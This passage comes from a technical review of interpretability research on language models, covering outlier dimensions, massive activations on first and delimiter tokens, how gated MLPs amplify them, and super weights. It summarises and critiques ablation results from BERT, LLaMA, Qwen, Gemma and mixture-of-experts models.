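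Replacing $x_\rho$ with its mean just before the classifier would test whether the decision needs it, and replacing it with the value from a sentence with the opposite label would test whether it can change the decision. Rudman and colleagues ran neither test. Kovaleva and colleagues removed outlier dimensions from fine-tuned BERT, but this disturbed every layer, so their results don't answer either question.

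Large variance may not imply large influence, at least in GPT-2. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) compared the directions in which final hidden states vary most with the directions that most affect the output. The two sets are roughly the same in Pythia and Qwen but differ in the GPT-2 family. In a steering test, the eight directions with the most variance moved the output a fifth as much as random directions did. The paper studied next-token prediction, though, and fine-tuning for classification could bring the two sets closer together.

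### Task subspaces in the weights

*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) also connects "outlier dimensions" with task-specific knowledge, but uses the term for individual weights, not coordinates of the hidden state. It treats an encoder layer of BERT-base as a point in a space with 7,087,872 dimensions, one for each weight, and fine-tuning as moving that point.

They saved the model after each of 32 passes over the training data (64 for MNLI) and extracted the main directions of this movement, *V*. Then they fine-tuned the original model again, allowing each layer to move only along those directions:

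$$\theta=\theta_0+V\,t$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the layer's pre-trained weights and *t* has 32 entries, one per direction. The embeddings and the classifier remained trainable. BERT averaged 81.2 over eight GLUE tasks this way, compared with 82.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 72.5 with random directions. The directions came from a successful run on the same task, which makes the high score less surprising. Directions from the seven other tasks gave 76.5, compared with 70.8 for a similar number of random ones, so the useful directions are partly shared between tasks.

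During fine-tuning, a few weights change far more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues zeroed these weights, about 0.3% of the encoder, and then fine-tuned BERT. Its scores fell to about the level of guessing on all eight tasks, including a drop from 92.0% to 50.9% on SST-2. Zeroing the same number of random weights left the SST-2 score at 91.8%. Zeroing only the top weight in each layer had almost no effect on scores, whereas removing one outlier coordinate from every layer of BERT can seriously harm its performance.

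The two kinds of outlier may still be related. Zhang and colleagues list where the ten most extreme weights in each layer are. Of these 120 weights, 37 are LayerNorm gains, although gains make up only 0.02% of a layer. The list doesn't give the gains' coordinates, so we can't tell whether they include dimensions 308 and 381. The large share of gains also points to a weakness in the control, since a random sample of weights contains very few gains. Damage to normalization, rather than a loss of task knowledge, could explain part of the collapse.

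### Instruction-tuned and generative models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the one-dimension test on an instruction-tuned model, meaning one trained to follow written requests. Rudman and colleagues limit their result to small models and two-class tasks.

In the closest extension, *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025) removed outlier dimensions from Flan-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Google in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the answer. They selected dimensions whose normalization gains lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and set those gains to zero in every layer. They then tested the models on MNLI, QNLI, RTE and SST-2 without fine-tuning on the individual tasks. The table gives the average accuracy.

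| Model | Intact | 4 outliers removed | 4 others removed | 100 outliers removed | 100 others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 66.0 | 58.9 | 65.2 | too few outliers | 60.3 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 81.4 | 78.7 | 80.5 | too few outliers | 72.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 86.1 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 49.6 | 84.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 87.0 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 50.2 | 87.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 88.3 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 83.4 | 87.7 |

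Removing outliers hurts performance more than removing other dimensions at every model size, though removing four does little harm in the larger models. The effect also depends on the task. Without 20 outliers, Flan-T5-Base does no better than guessing on MNLI, QNLI and RTE, but its SST-2 accuracy falls only from 92.3% to 86.5%. These experiments set dimensions to zero, so they don't show whether the outliers' values encode the task label.

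Zhao and colleagues address the question of information more directly with an experiment on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They trained a four-layer BERT on SST-2 while having it match only some of the larger model's dimensions. Matching the 5% with the largest standard deviations gave most of the benefit of matching all of them, while matching the 5% with the smallest gave none. However, a squared-error loss responds more strongly to dimensions with large values. In the larger model's last layer, dimension 308 has a standard deviation of 5.04, compared with a median of about 0.58, so its variance is about 75 times the median. The small model may have learned more from the high-variance dimensions simply because their errors contributed more to the loss.

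Other recent work shows that single coordinates of generative models can encode some categories. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) found a small set of dimensions, at the same indices from the middle layers to the last, that distinguish languages. Changing their values switches the language of the output while preserving its meaning, so the model uses them. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) found dimensions that respond differently to school questions about mathematics and biology. But language and subject are properties of a text, not answers to a classification task.

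The closest work on how hidden states encode answers studies directions rather than individual dimensions. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) gave Llama and Gemma models eight solved examples in the prompt, on tasks including SST-2 and RTE, and studied how the hidden states separate by label. It relates this separation to the unembedding vectors of the label words, which can have components in every coordinate. The last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues examined in newer decoders mostly favour frequent words.

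GPT-2 may also be an unusual model to generalize from, because so much of its variance is in a few dimensions. In the language models that *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured, the top dimension held about 9% of the total variance on average, and never more than 17%. In GPT-2, a dimension with a variance of 3,512 would hold more than half the total unless the other 767 averaged more than 4.6 each.

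## Massive activations on first and delimiter tokens

The outlier dimensions that track token frequency, position or task labels are large on many tokens, whereas massive activations occur on only a few tokens per text. Massive activations are single values above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more. Sun and colleagues usually found four in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. All of them are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first period or newline. A text with neither a period nor a newline has only two, both on the first token.

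In one example, the four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first is 1.69 times the second, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, so one of the two tokens seems to have the same pattern of activations as the other at a smaller scale.

### Which tokens have them

Sun and colleagues sorted language models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
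| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, delimiter tokens and some words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The three sizes of LLaMA2 fall into three different groups, so the model family doesn't determine which tokens have massive activations. Context can also matter, since LLaMA2-70B has them on the token "2" in dates and years, but not on every number.

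Almost any token can produce massive activations at the start of a text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the items that failed to produce them in the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values, probably because they seldom appeared in the training text.

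Sun and colleagues suggested in 2024 why massive activations might appear on these tokens. In a decoder, every later token can attend to the first one, so a value stored there is available throughout the text. Periods and words such as "of" carry little meaning, so little is lost if large values overwhelm the rest of their hidden states. Image models offer some support for the first idea. CLIP and DINOv2 have no causal mask, so no patch has this advantage, and their massive activations appear on different patches in different images.

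Massive activations can also occur on tokens other than first tokens and delimiters. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found them on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B.

Instruction tuning has little effect on massive activations. In the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral-7B, they are about the same size and in the same places as in the base models, although the instruction-tuned Mixtral loses those on newlines.

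### From which layer to which

In many models, massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer, stay about the same through the middle of the network and vanish near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the blocks that add and cancel them. The table converts their block numbers into layers.

| Model | Layers | Values appear in layer | Values disappear in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
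| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

This agrees with the 2024 study, in which the values in LLaMA2-7B stayed nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for LLaMA-3.2-1B, with one sharp jump in the second layer and almost no change until the late layers.

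Owen and colleagues found no such plateau in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, where the values keep growing from layer to layer. These models also normalize the output of each block, which may contribute to the difference.

### How little the values vary

Sun and colleagues recorded the values over 100 sequences to see whether they depend on the text. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the two largest values and of a value of median size.

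| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | −787.8 ± 8.0 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The massive activations hardly vary relative to their size. Their standard deviation is about 5.5% of their mean in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B, while the standard deviation of the median-sized values is larger than their mean.

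In absolute terms, however, a deviation of 141 is several hundred times that of an ordinary value. Much of this variation probably never reaches the next block, because RMSNorm divides by a number that depends almost entirely on the two massive values. If both grow by 5%, the divisor grows by about 5% too, and the next block receives nearly the same two numbers as before. Both values in LLaMA2-7B vary by 5.5%, which is consistent with their growing and shrinking together, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that large values on the same token keep nearly fixed ratios.

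### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations in a single hidden state, at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the network run normally. The residual stream carries each value forward, so one change affects all the later layers.

They either set the values to zero or replaced them with their averages over 100 sequences. They measured perplexity on WikiText, web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks.

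| Model | Intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75 |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94 |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94 |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50 |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92 |

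Random guessing would score about 40% on the five tasks, so neither model keeps any useful ability without these values. The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow. When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B, they measured a perplexity of 8,977 on WikiText, which is still a collapse, given that guessing uniformly over the model's 32,000 vocabulary tokens would give 32,000.

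As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized values and saw no drop in performance. This control is weak because zeroing median-sized values barely changes the hidden state. Comparing the effects of setting the massive activations to zero and setting them to their mean is much more informative.

Setting the values to their mean raises perplexity by at most 0.02 across the three test sets, even though the means came from a separate collection of text, RedPajama. LLaMA2 therefore depends on the values being near their usual size, but hardly on how they vary from text to text. Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms. By the earlier definitions, this result is evidence that the values are machinery rather than a feature.

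### What the mean-ablation leaves open

The researchers put each average back on the token where the massive activation had been, so their experiment removes variation in size but preserves the information in the location. In LLaMA2-7B, later layers could use a value near 2,500 to identify the first token or the token that ends the first sentence, even if that value were the same in every text.

One could test this by moving the values to an ordinary token and checking whether the model treats that token as the first. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues did so. In the closest experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the signals of the first two positions in GPT-2, and attention to the first token almost disappeared.

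The experiment also doesn't show that a constant is the best thing to store there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that when a token has massive activations, its whole hidden state, not only the largest values, stays very similar across layers and inputs. The researchers made these hidden states less rigid and saw improvements on several tasks, so a model can depend on a constant that also limits it.

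### Models that barely need them

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in many language models but removed them only from LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Owen and colleagues extended the test to 17 models. They placed a start-of-text token before each input, as developers usually do. Like Sun and colleagues, they changed the massive activations only in the layer where those activations first appear.

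| Model | WikiText perplexity, intact | Values set to zero | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.8 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 2.3 |
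| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.005 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | −0.002 |

Six models collapse without their massive activations, three are badly damaged, and eight hardly change. An eighteenth model, OLMo-2-7B, has no massive activations, although its predecessor, OLMo-7B, is one of the six that collapse. In Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, perplexity rises far above the size of any vocabulary, so the damaged models assign high probability to wrong tokens. Replacing the massive activations with their means leaves WikiText perplexity unchanged in all six models that collapse.

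No simple property predicts which models are damaged. Most of the models with ungated MLPs (GPT-2, OPT, Phi-2 and Falcon-2-11B) are unaffected, but so are Phi-4 and several Gemma models, which have gated MLPs. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since Gemma-3-4B is badly damaged while Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B are not. Owen and colleagues noticed only a weak tendency for the damage to be greater in models whose massive activations jump up early, stay flat and drop sharply at the end.

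The intervention itself could produce that pattern. If a value jumps to 2,500 in one layer and nothing is added later, zeroing it there removes it permanently. But if it first reaches 150 in layer 3 and grows to 3,000 by layer 20, zeroing it in layer 3 removes only 5% of the final value. The effects may therefore be small in models such as Falcon-2-11B, whose values rise in several steps, because most of the massive activation survived. Zeroing the values in every layer would show whether this is the reason.

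Another reason Phi-2's result is weak evidence is that the intact model's perplexity of 64 is very high. This is probably because the test texts had 4,096 tokens and Microsoft trained Phi-2 on sequences of at most 2,048.

### Without a start-of-text token

Owen and colleagues also ran every model without the start-of-text token. LLaMA2-7B still had massive activations, and zeroing them still made its performance collapse. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B no longer had any and predicted text much worse, with Gemma-2-9B's perplexity on WikiText rising from 6.38 to 122.6.

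Most of this damage probably has a cause other than the missing massive activations, such as an input unlike those in training. When Gemma-2-9B keeps its start-of-text token and loses only the massive activations, its perplexity is 7.09. This comparison would be misleading if later layers recreated the zeroed values.

The Gemma-3 models keep smaller massive activations without the token, and replacing massive activations with their mean works less well in these models. On C4, Gemma-3-12B has a perplexity of 24.91 when intact, 27.92 with the values set to zero and 26.75 with the values set to their mean, so more than half of the increase remains when the mean is used. Variation in the values may matter in this model. But Owen and colleagues used one average for the first token and one for all other tokens, and Gemma-3-12B has massive activations on many kinds of words, so a shared average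 may fit none of them well.

### Sizes in newer models

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the largest values in recent models on 5,000 texts that included web pages, code and mathematics. They count 20 of 24 models as meeting Sun and colleagues' definition, but the magnitudes they list for two of the 20, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, are less than 1,000 times the listed median.

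| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude on that token | Meets the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | no |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | no |

Qwen2.5-1.5B fails because its other values are also fairly large, while the two Qwen3.5 models fail because their peaks are small. At the other extreme, Gemma-3's values exceed the maximum of float16, a common 16-bit format, which is about 65,500, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in 32 bits.

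A massive activation that is nearly constant across texts can still grow during training. In Ling-mini, the peak value rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Chen and colleagues found peak activations 14 to 23 times lower in such models than in ordinary models of similar size and family. But some mixture-of-experts models still have large peaks, such as 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b and 7,100 in Mixtral.

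Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations to a few experts. They compared the effects of switching off these experts with those of switching off random ones.

| Model | Experts removed | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2 → 55.0 |
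| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3 → 43.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8 → 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.6 → 1.8 |

Removing random experts changed perplexity by at most 0.03 and average accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the three experts eliminated the massive activations.

However, switching off an expert removes its entire output, not only the massive activations. The experiment shows that the models depend on these experts, but not how much of the damage comes from losing those activations.

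DeepSeek-R1 was tested on harder problems than the other models, in mathematics, science and programming. Its perplexity rose by just over half, but its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 79.3% to zero. These problems take many steps to solve, so small errors can add up. Perplexity may therefore understate what a model loses, and some of the models that seemed unaffected in Owen and colleagues' tests might do worse on long reasoning tasks.

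### Models with few full-attention layers

Some recent models use full attention in only a fraction of their layers. The other layers use a more efficient method, often linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these hybrids peak just before each full-attention layer instead of forming one long plateau.

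Massive activations fall less between peaks when more of the layers use full attention. In hybrid models with 1.3 billion parameters, the values between peaks averaged 7 to 27% of peak height when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78 to 93% when one in three did. The same arrangement of peaks and plateaus appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5. The values in Qwen3.5 may be small because its full-attention layers have a gate on their output. Adding such a gate to smaller models shrank the peaks but did not remove them.

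Deleting the four largest coordinates at the input of every full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22 to 64% in six hybrid models. Like other zero-ablations, this doesn't show whether the models need the coordinates as constants or for the information they carry. In an experiment more informative about what the values are for, Su, Sun and colleagues trained models with a single full-attention layer, placed early, in the middle or late in the network. Each time, the peak formed directly before that layer.

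## How a network produces a massive activation

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's hidden state looks ordinary until the MLP of layer 2 adds about 2,500 to one coordinate. The blocks in the middle of the network then change that coordinate by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so it stays large. Three papers from 2026 trace the jump to an early MLP block but give conflicting explanations of what triggers it.

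### The first token before the jump

A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so every head returns the token's own value vector. If $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, the attention block adds

$$\sum_i W_O^{(i)}W_V^{(i)}\,\tilde h = W_{VO}\,\tilde h$$

where *i* runs over the heads. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same in every prompt. Since MLP blocks also process each token separately, nothing that happens to the first token depends on the rest of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that this fixed linear map steers first tokens toward a trigger direction, meaning a direction to which one early MLP responds extremely strongly.

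Gu and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since every copy of a repeated token went through the same computation as the first and developed massive activations.

The embeddings of different words presumably share a component that the map strengthens, since a fixed map alone doesn't explain why almost any word ends up near the same direction. This would fit the exceptions, which are mostly rare characters with barely trained embeddings. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed the map steering words toward that direction but did not alter the map to test this effect.

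### Quadratic growth in a gated MLP

A gated MLP multiplies two projections of its input. If both projections grow with the same quantity, their product grows with its square.

In a hypothetical MLP with one neuron, *x* is the input's component along the trigger direction, and the gate and up weights are both 2. The neuron writes to dimension A with a weight of 3 and to dimension B with a weight of −1.8, so A receives 3 · SiLU(2*x*) · 2*x*.

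| *x* | SiLU(2*x*) | 2*x* | Added to A | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.00 | −16 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 | 2.2 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 2 | 10.6 | −6.3 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 4 | 47.1 | −28.3 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 8 | 191.9 | −115.2 |
| 8 | 16.00 | 16 | 768.0 | −460.8 |

For large positive *x*, SiLU(2*x*) is almost equal to 2*x*, so A receives about 12*x*² and doubling *x* quadruples the output. For large negative *x*, SiLU(2*x*) is close to zero, so the neuron adds almost nothing to A or B. The ratio of A to B is −1.67 in every row where the neuron is active, because both dimensions receive the same product. The two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B average 2,557 and −1,507, a ratio of −1.70.

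A real MLP has thousands of neurons. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the gate and up weights of neuron *i*. If SiLU leaves the gate values roughly unchanged, the output in dimension *k* is

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\mathrm{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is far larger than all the others. These dimensions also share nearly the same leading eigenvector *s*, which is the trigger direction. The output therefore simplifies to

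$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the input and *s*. The factor *d* appears because RMSNorm scales the input to length $\sqrt d$, with the gains folded into the weights. For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/*d*, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. For an input aligned with *s*, the output is $d\lambda_k$, which is 4,096 times as large in LLaMA2-7B. A cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024 times the typical output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the MLP a "directional quadratic amplifier". Matrices $S_k$ this large occur only in the blocks that create or cancel massive activations.

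They also trained LLaMA-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing only the MLP design.

| Block design | Perplexity | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP (as in LLaMA) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Ungated MLP with GeLU, a function similar to SiLU | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention blocks in place of MLPs | 10.8 | 637 |

All four models developed massive activations. In the last two, the values built up over several layers instead of jumping in a single layer. The ungated MLP produced activations almost as large as the gated one did, although its output grows only linearly for large inputs. LLaMA therefore produces these values through quadratic growth, but a model can produce them without it.

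### How periods and newlines reach the same state

A period in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so its attention output could depend on the context. But according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which makes their attention output close to the fixed linear map that the first token receives.

They trace this to the gains of RMSNorm. RMSNorm scales all vectors to the same length, then multiplies each coordinate by its gain, so a vector ends up longer if its large coordinates have large gains. With gains of 2 and 1, for example, the vector (1.26, 0.63) ends up with a length of 2.6, while (0.63, 1.26) ends up with 1.8. The embeddings of periods and newlines point in almost the same direction as the gain vector, so they become unusually long. A longer vector produces a longer query and a longer key, so a token's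 score with itself grows with the square of its length, while its scores with other tokens grow only linearly. If the score with itself is positive, this favours the token attending to itself.

This explanation predicts more massive activations than LLaMA2-7B has. Every period has the same embedding and should attend to itself in the same way, yet usually only the first period or newline has massive activations. The massive activation on the first period can't be what prevents them on later periods, because the attention blocks of layers 1 and 2 run before the MLP creates it.

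Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, report instead that initial and non-initial tokens acquire their large values through different computations. They also describe a trigger direction, but they derive it by approximating the blocks linearly and taking the input direction that the resulting matrix stretches most.

### One input dimension as the trigger

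*Massive Activation Gating Channel* locates the trigger for a massive activation in a single coordinate of the MLP's input. The researchers fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens. In one example, dimension 894 of the input to the layer 2 MLP was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the other four. All other coordinates of the first token's input had magnitudes below 2.

One experiment tested whether this coordinate causes the jump by giving the MLP random input vectors with the largest value moved to dimension 894. This produced massive activations in the output, while moving the largest value to dimension 0 or 1742 did not. With heavier-tailed random inputs, which contain larger extremes, the largest output value rose from about 40 to about 400.

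The paper also derives the quadratic growth for a single large coordinate. If dimension *i* has the value *x* and the rest of the input stays fixed, then for large positive *x* the output is approximately

$$y \approx x^2\sum_{j:\,W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(j,i)}>0} W_{\mathrm{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\mathrm{up}}^{(j,i)}\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is column *j* of the down-projection, the vector that neuron *j* writes to the residual stream. Neurons with negative gate weights drop out because SiLU closes their gates. For large negative *x* the condition reverses, so a different set of neurons is active. This explains why the trigger has a fixed sign in each model.

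In LLaMA-3.2-1B, almost all of the sum comes from one neuron when the input dimension *i* is 894. Neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients, and its column already has the shape of the massive activations. The researchers scanned all 2,048 input dimensions and found the most concentrated coefficients at 894.

They found a gating channel in all six models they examined. The last two columns of the table compare the vector of gate values before and after SiLU, to test the assumption that SiLU leaves them roughly unchanged. Both measures would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

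| Model | Layer | Input dimension | Sign | Main neurons | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
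| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

*Massive Activation Gating Channel* concludes that the assumption approximately holds only in LLaMA2-7B, the model in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied the amplifier most closely. It clearly fails in the two Qwen-based models.

Quadratic growth can still occur despite that failure, because it requires only that the few neurons writing the massive values have large positive gates. The gating-channel formula describes the same condition. The comparison, however, covers all neurons, and SiLU changes the whole vector a great deal if many gates close. In the Qwen models, calculating $S_k$ from all neurons fails because it includes many that are switched off.

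A further experiment casts doubt on the claim that one coordinate controls everything. The researchers ran LLaMA-3.2-1B on ten ordinary sentences, set the first token's value in dimension 894 to different numbers, and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 at all values from −2.5 up, including zero, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. The researchers show that massive activations are present at +25 and absent at −25, but this leaves their size at zero unknown. If the activations survive at zero, the first token's other coordinates must be enough to keep the gate open.

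A direction spread across many coordinates would explain that result, and it could still have one especially large component. One could check this in LLaMA2-7B from entry 310 of the eigenvector *s*, but neither paper reports its value.

### The emergence layer

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places more emphasis on the normalization just before the MLP. In Qwen3-4B, the paper's main example, this RMSNorm affects the first token much as it affects the others until layer 7, which the paper calls the "Massive Emergence Layer". There, its output for the first token becomes much larger, and more of the output's squared length is in the dimensions with the largest gains. The MLP then amplifies this output into a massive activation.

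The researchers removed each part of that layer in turn. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared and persisted, but was smaller. Without the MLP, large values still emerged in intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones. They conclude that the MLP generates and sustains the activation while the RMSNorm controls its size.

The second result is evidence against a single source, because something other than the layer 7 MLP must have produced the values that faded. Removing the RMSNorm is also an imprecise test, because it changes the scale of the entire input. Halving the input to a quadratic MLP cuts its output to a quarter, whatever the pattern of the gains.

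The gains could still connect this explanation to the gating channel, because a large gain in one dimension would turn a moderate value in the residual stream into the isolated peak that the MLP receives. Checking whether dimension 894 has one of the largest gains in layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-1B would test this.

The papers mostly agree on where the jump occurs, except in one family:

| Model | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | *Massive Activation Gating Channel* | *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* |
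|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4–5 | | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B family | | 5 (QwQ-32B) | 5 (instruction-tuned) |
| Llama-3.1-8B family | | 2 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) | 6 (base), 7 (instruction-tuned) |

DeepSeek made its distilled model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference of four or five layers between the two is unexpected. The papers' different criteria may explain it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel* looks for an MLP output above 100 that is also more than 10 times the median, while *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* looks for the sharpest growth from one layer to the next. In Llama-3.1, a first jump in layer 2 could meet the first criterion, and further growth in a later layer could meet the second.

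### Super weights

If one neuron writes most of a massive activation, a single weight can control it. The MLP's output in dimension *j* is the sum of every neuron's activation $a_k$ times its weight $W_{jk}$ in the down-projection. When one activation and its weight are both far larger than the rest, the sum is close to their product:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,a_k \approx W_{jk^*}\,a_{k^*}$$

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a single prompt to find weights that produce massive activations. They looked for the layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection have an extreme value. The position of the input peak gives the weight's column, and the position of the output peak gives its row. They then removed the weight and repeated the search until the largest activations had shrunk.

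Most models examined had no more than three "super weights", and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. The original LLaMA-7B has one, in the MLP of layer 3. Setting it to zero reduces the massive activation by 75% and ruins the model.

| LLaMA-7B | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | Mean accuracy on seven tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1 |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1 |
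| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2 |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical.

The last row of the table shows a test of whether the damage comes from losing the massive activation. Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put the activation back, and estimate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores, 56.93 on HellaSwag and 70.01 on Winogrande, match the intact model's to the second decimal, which could be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%. The WikiText loss recovers by only about 10%. Since the same weight acts on every token, removing it also changes other values, which restoring the activation does not fix.

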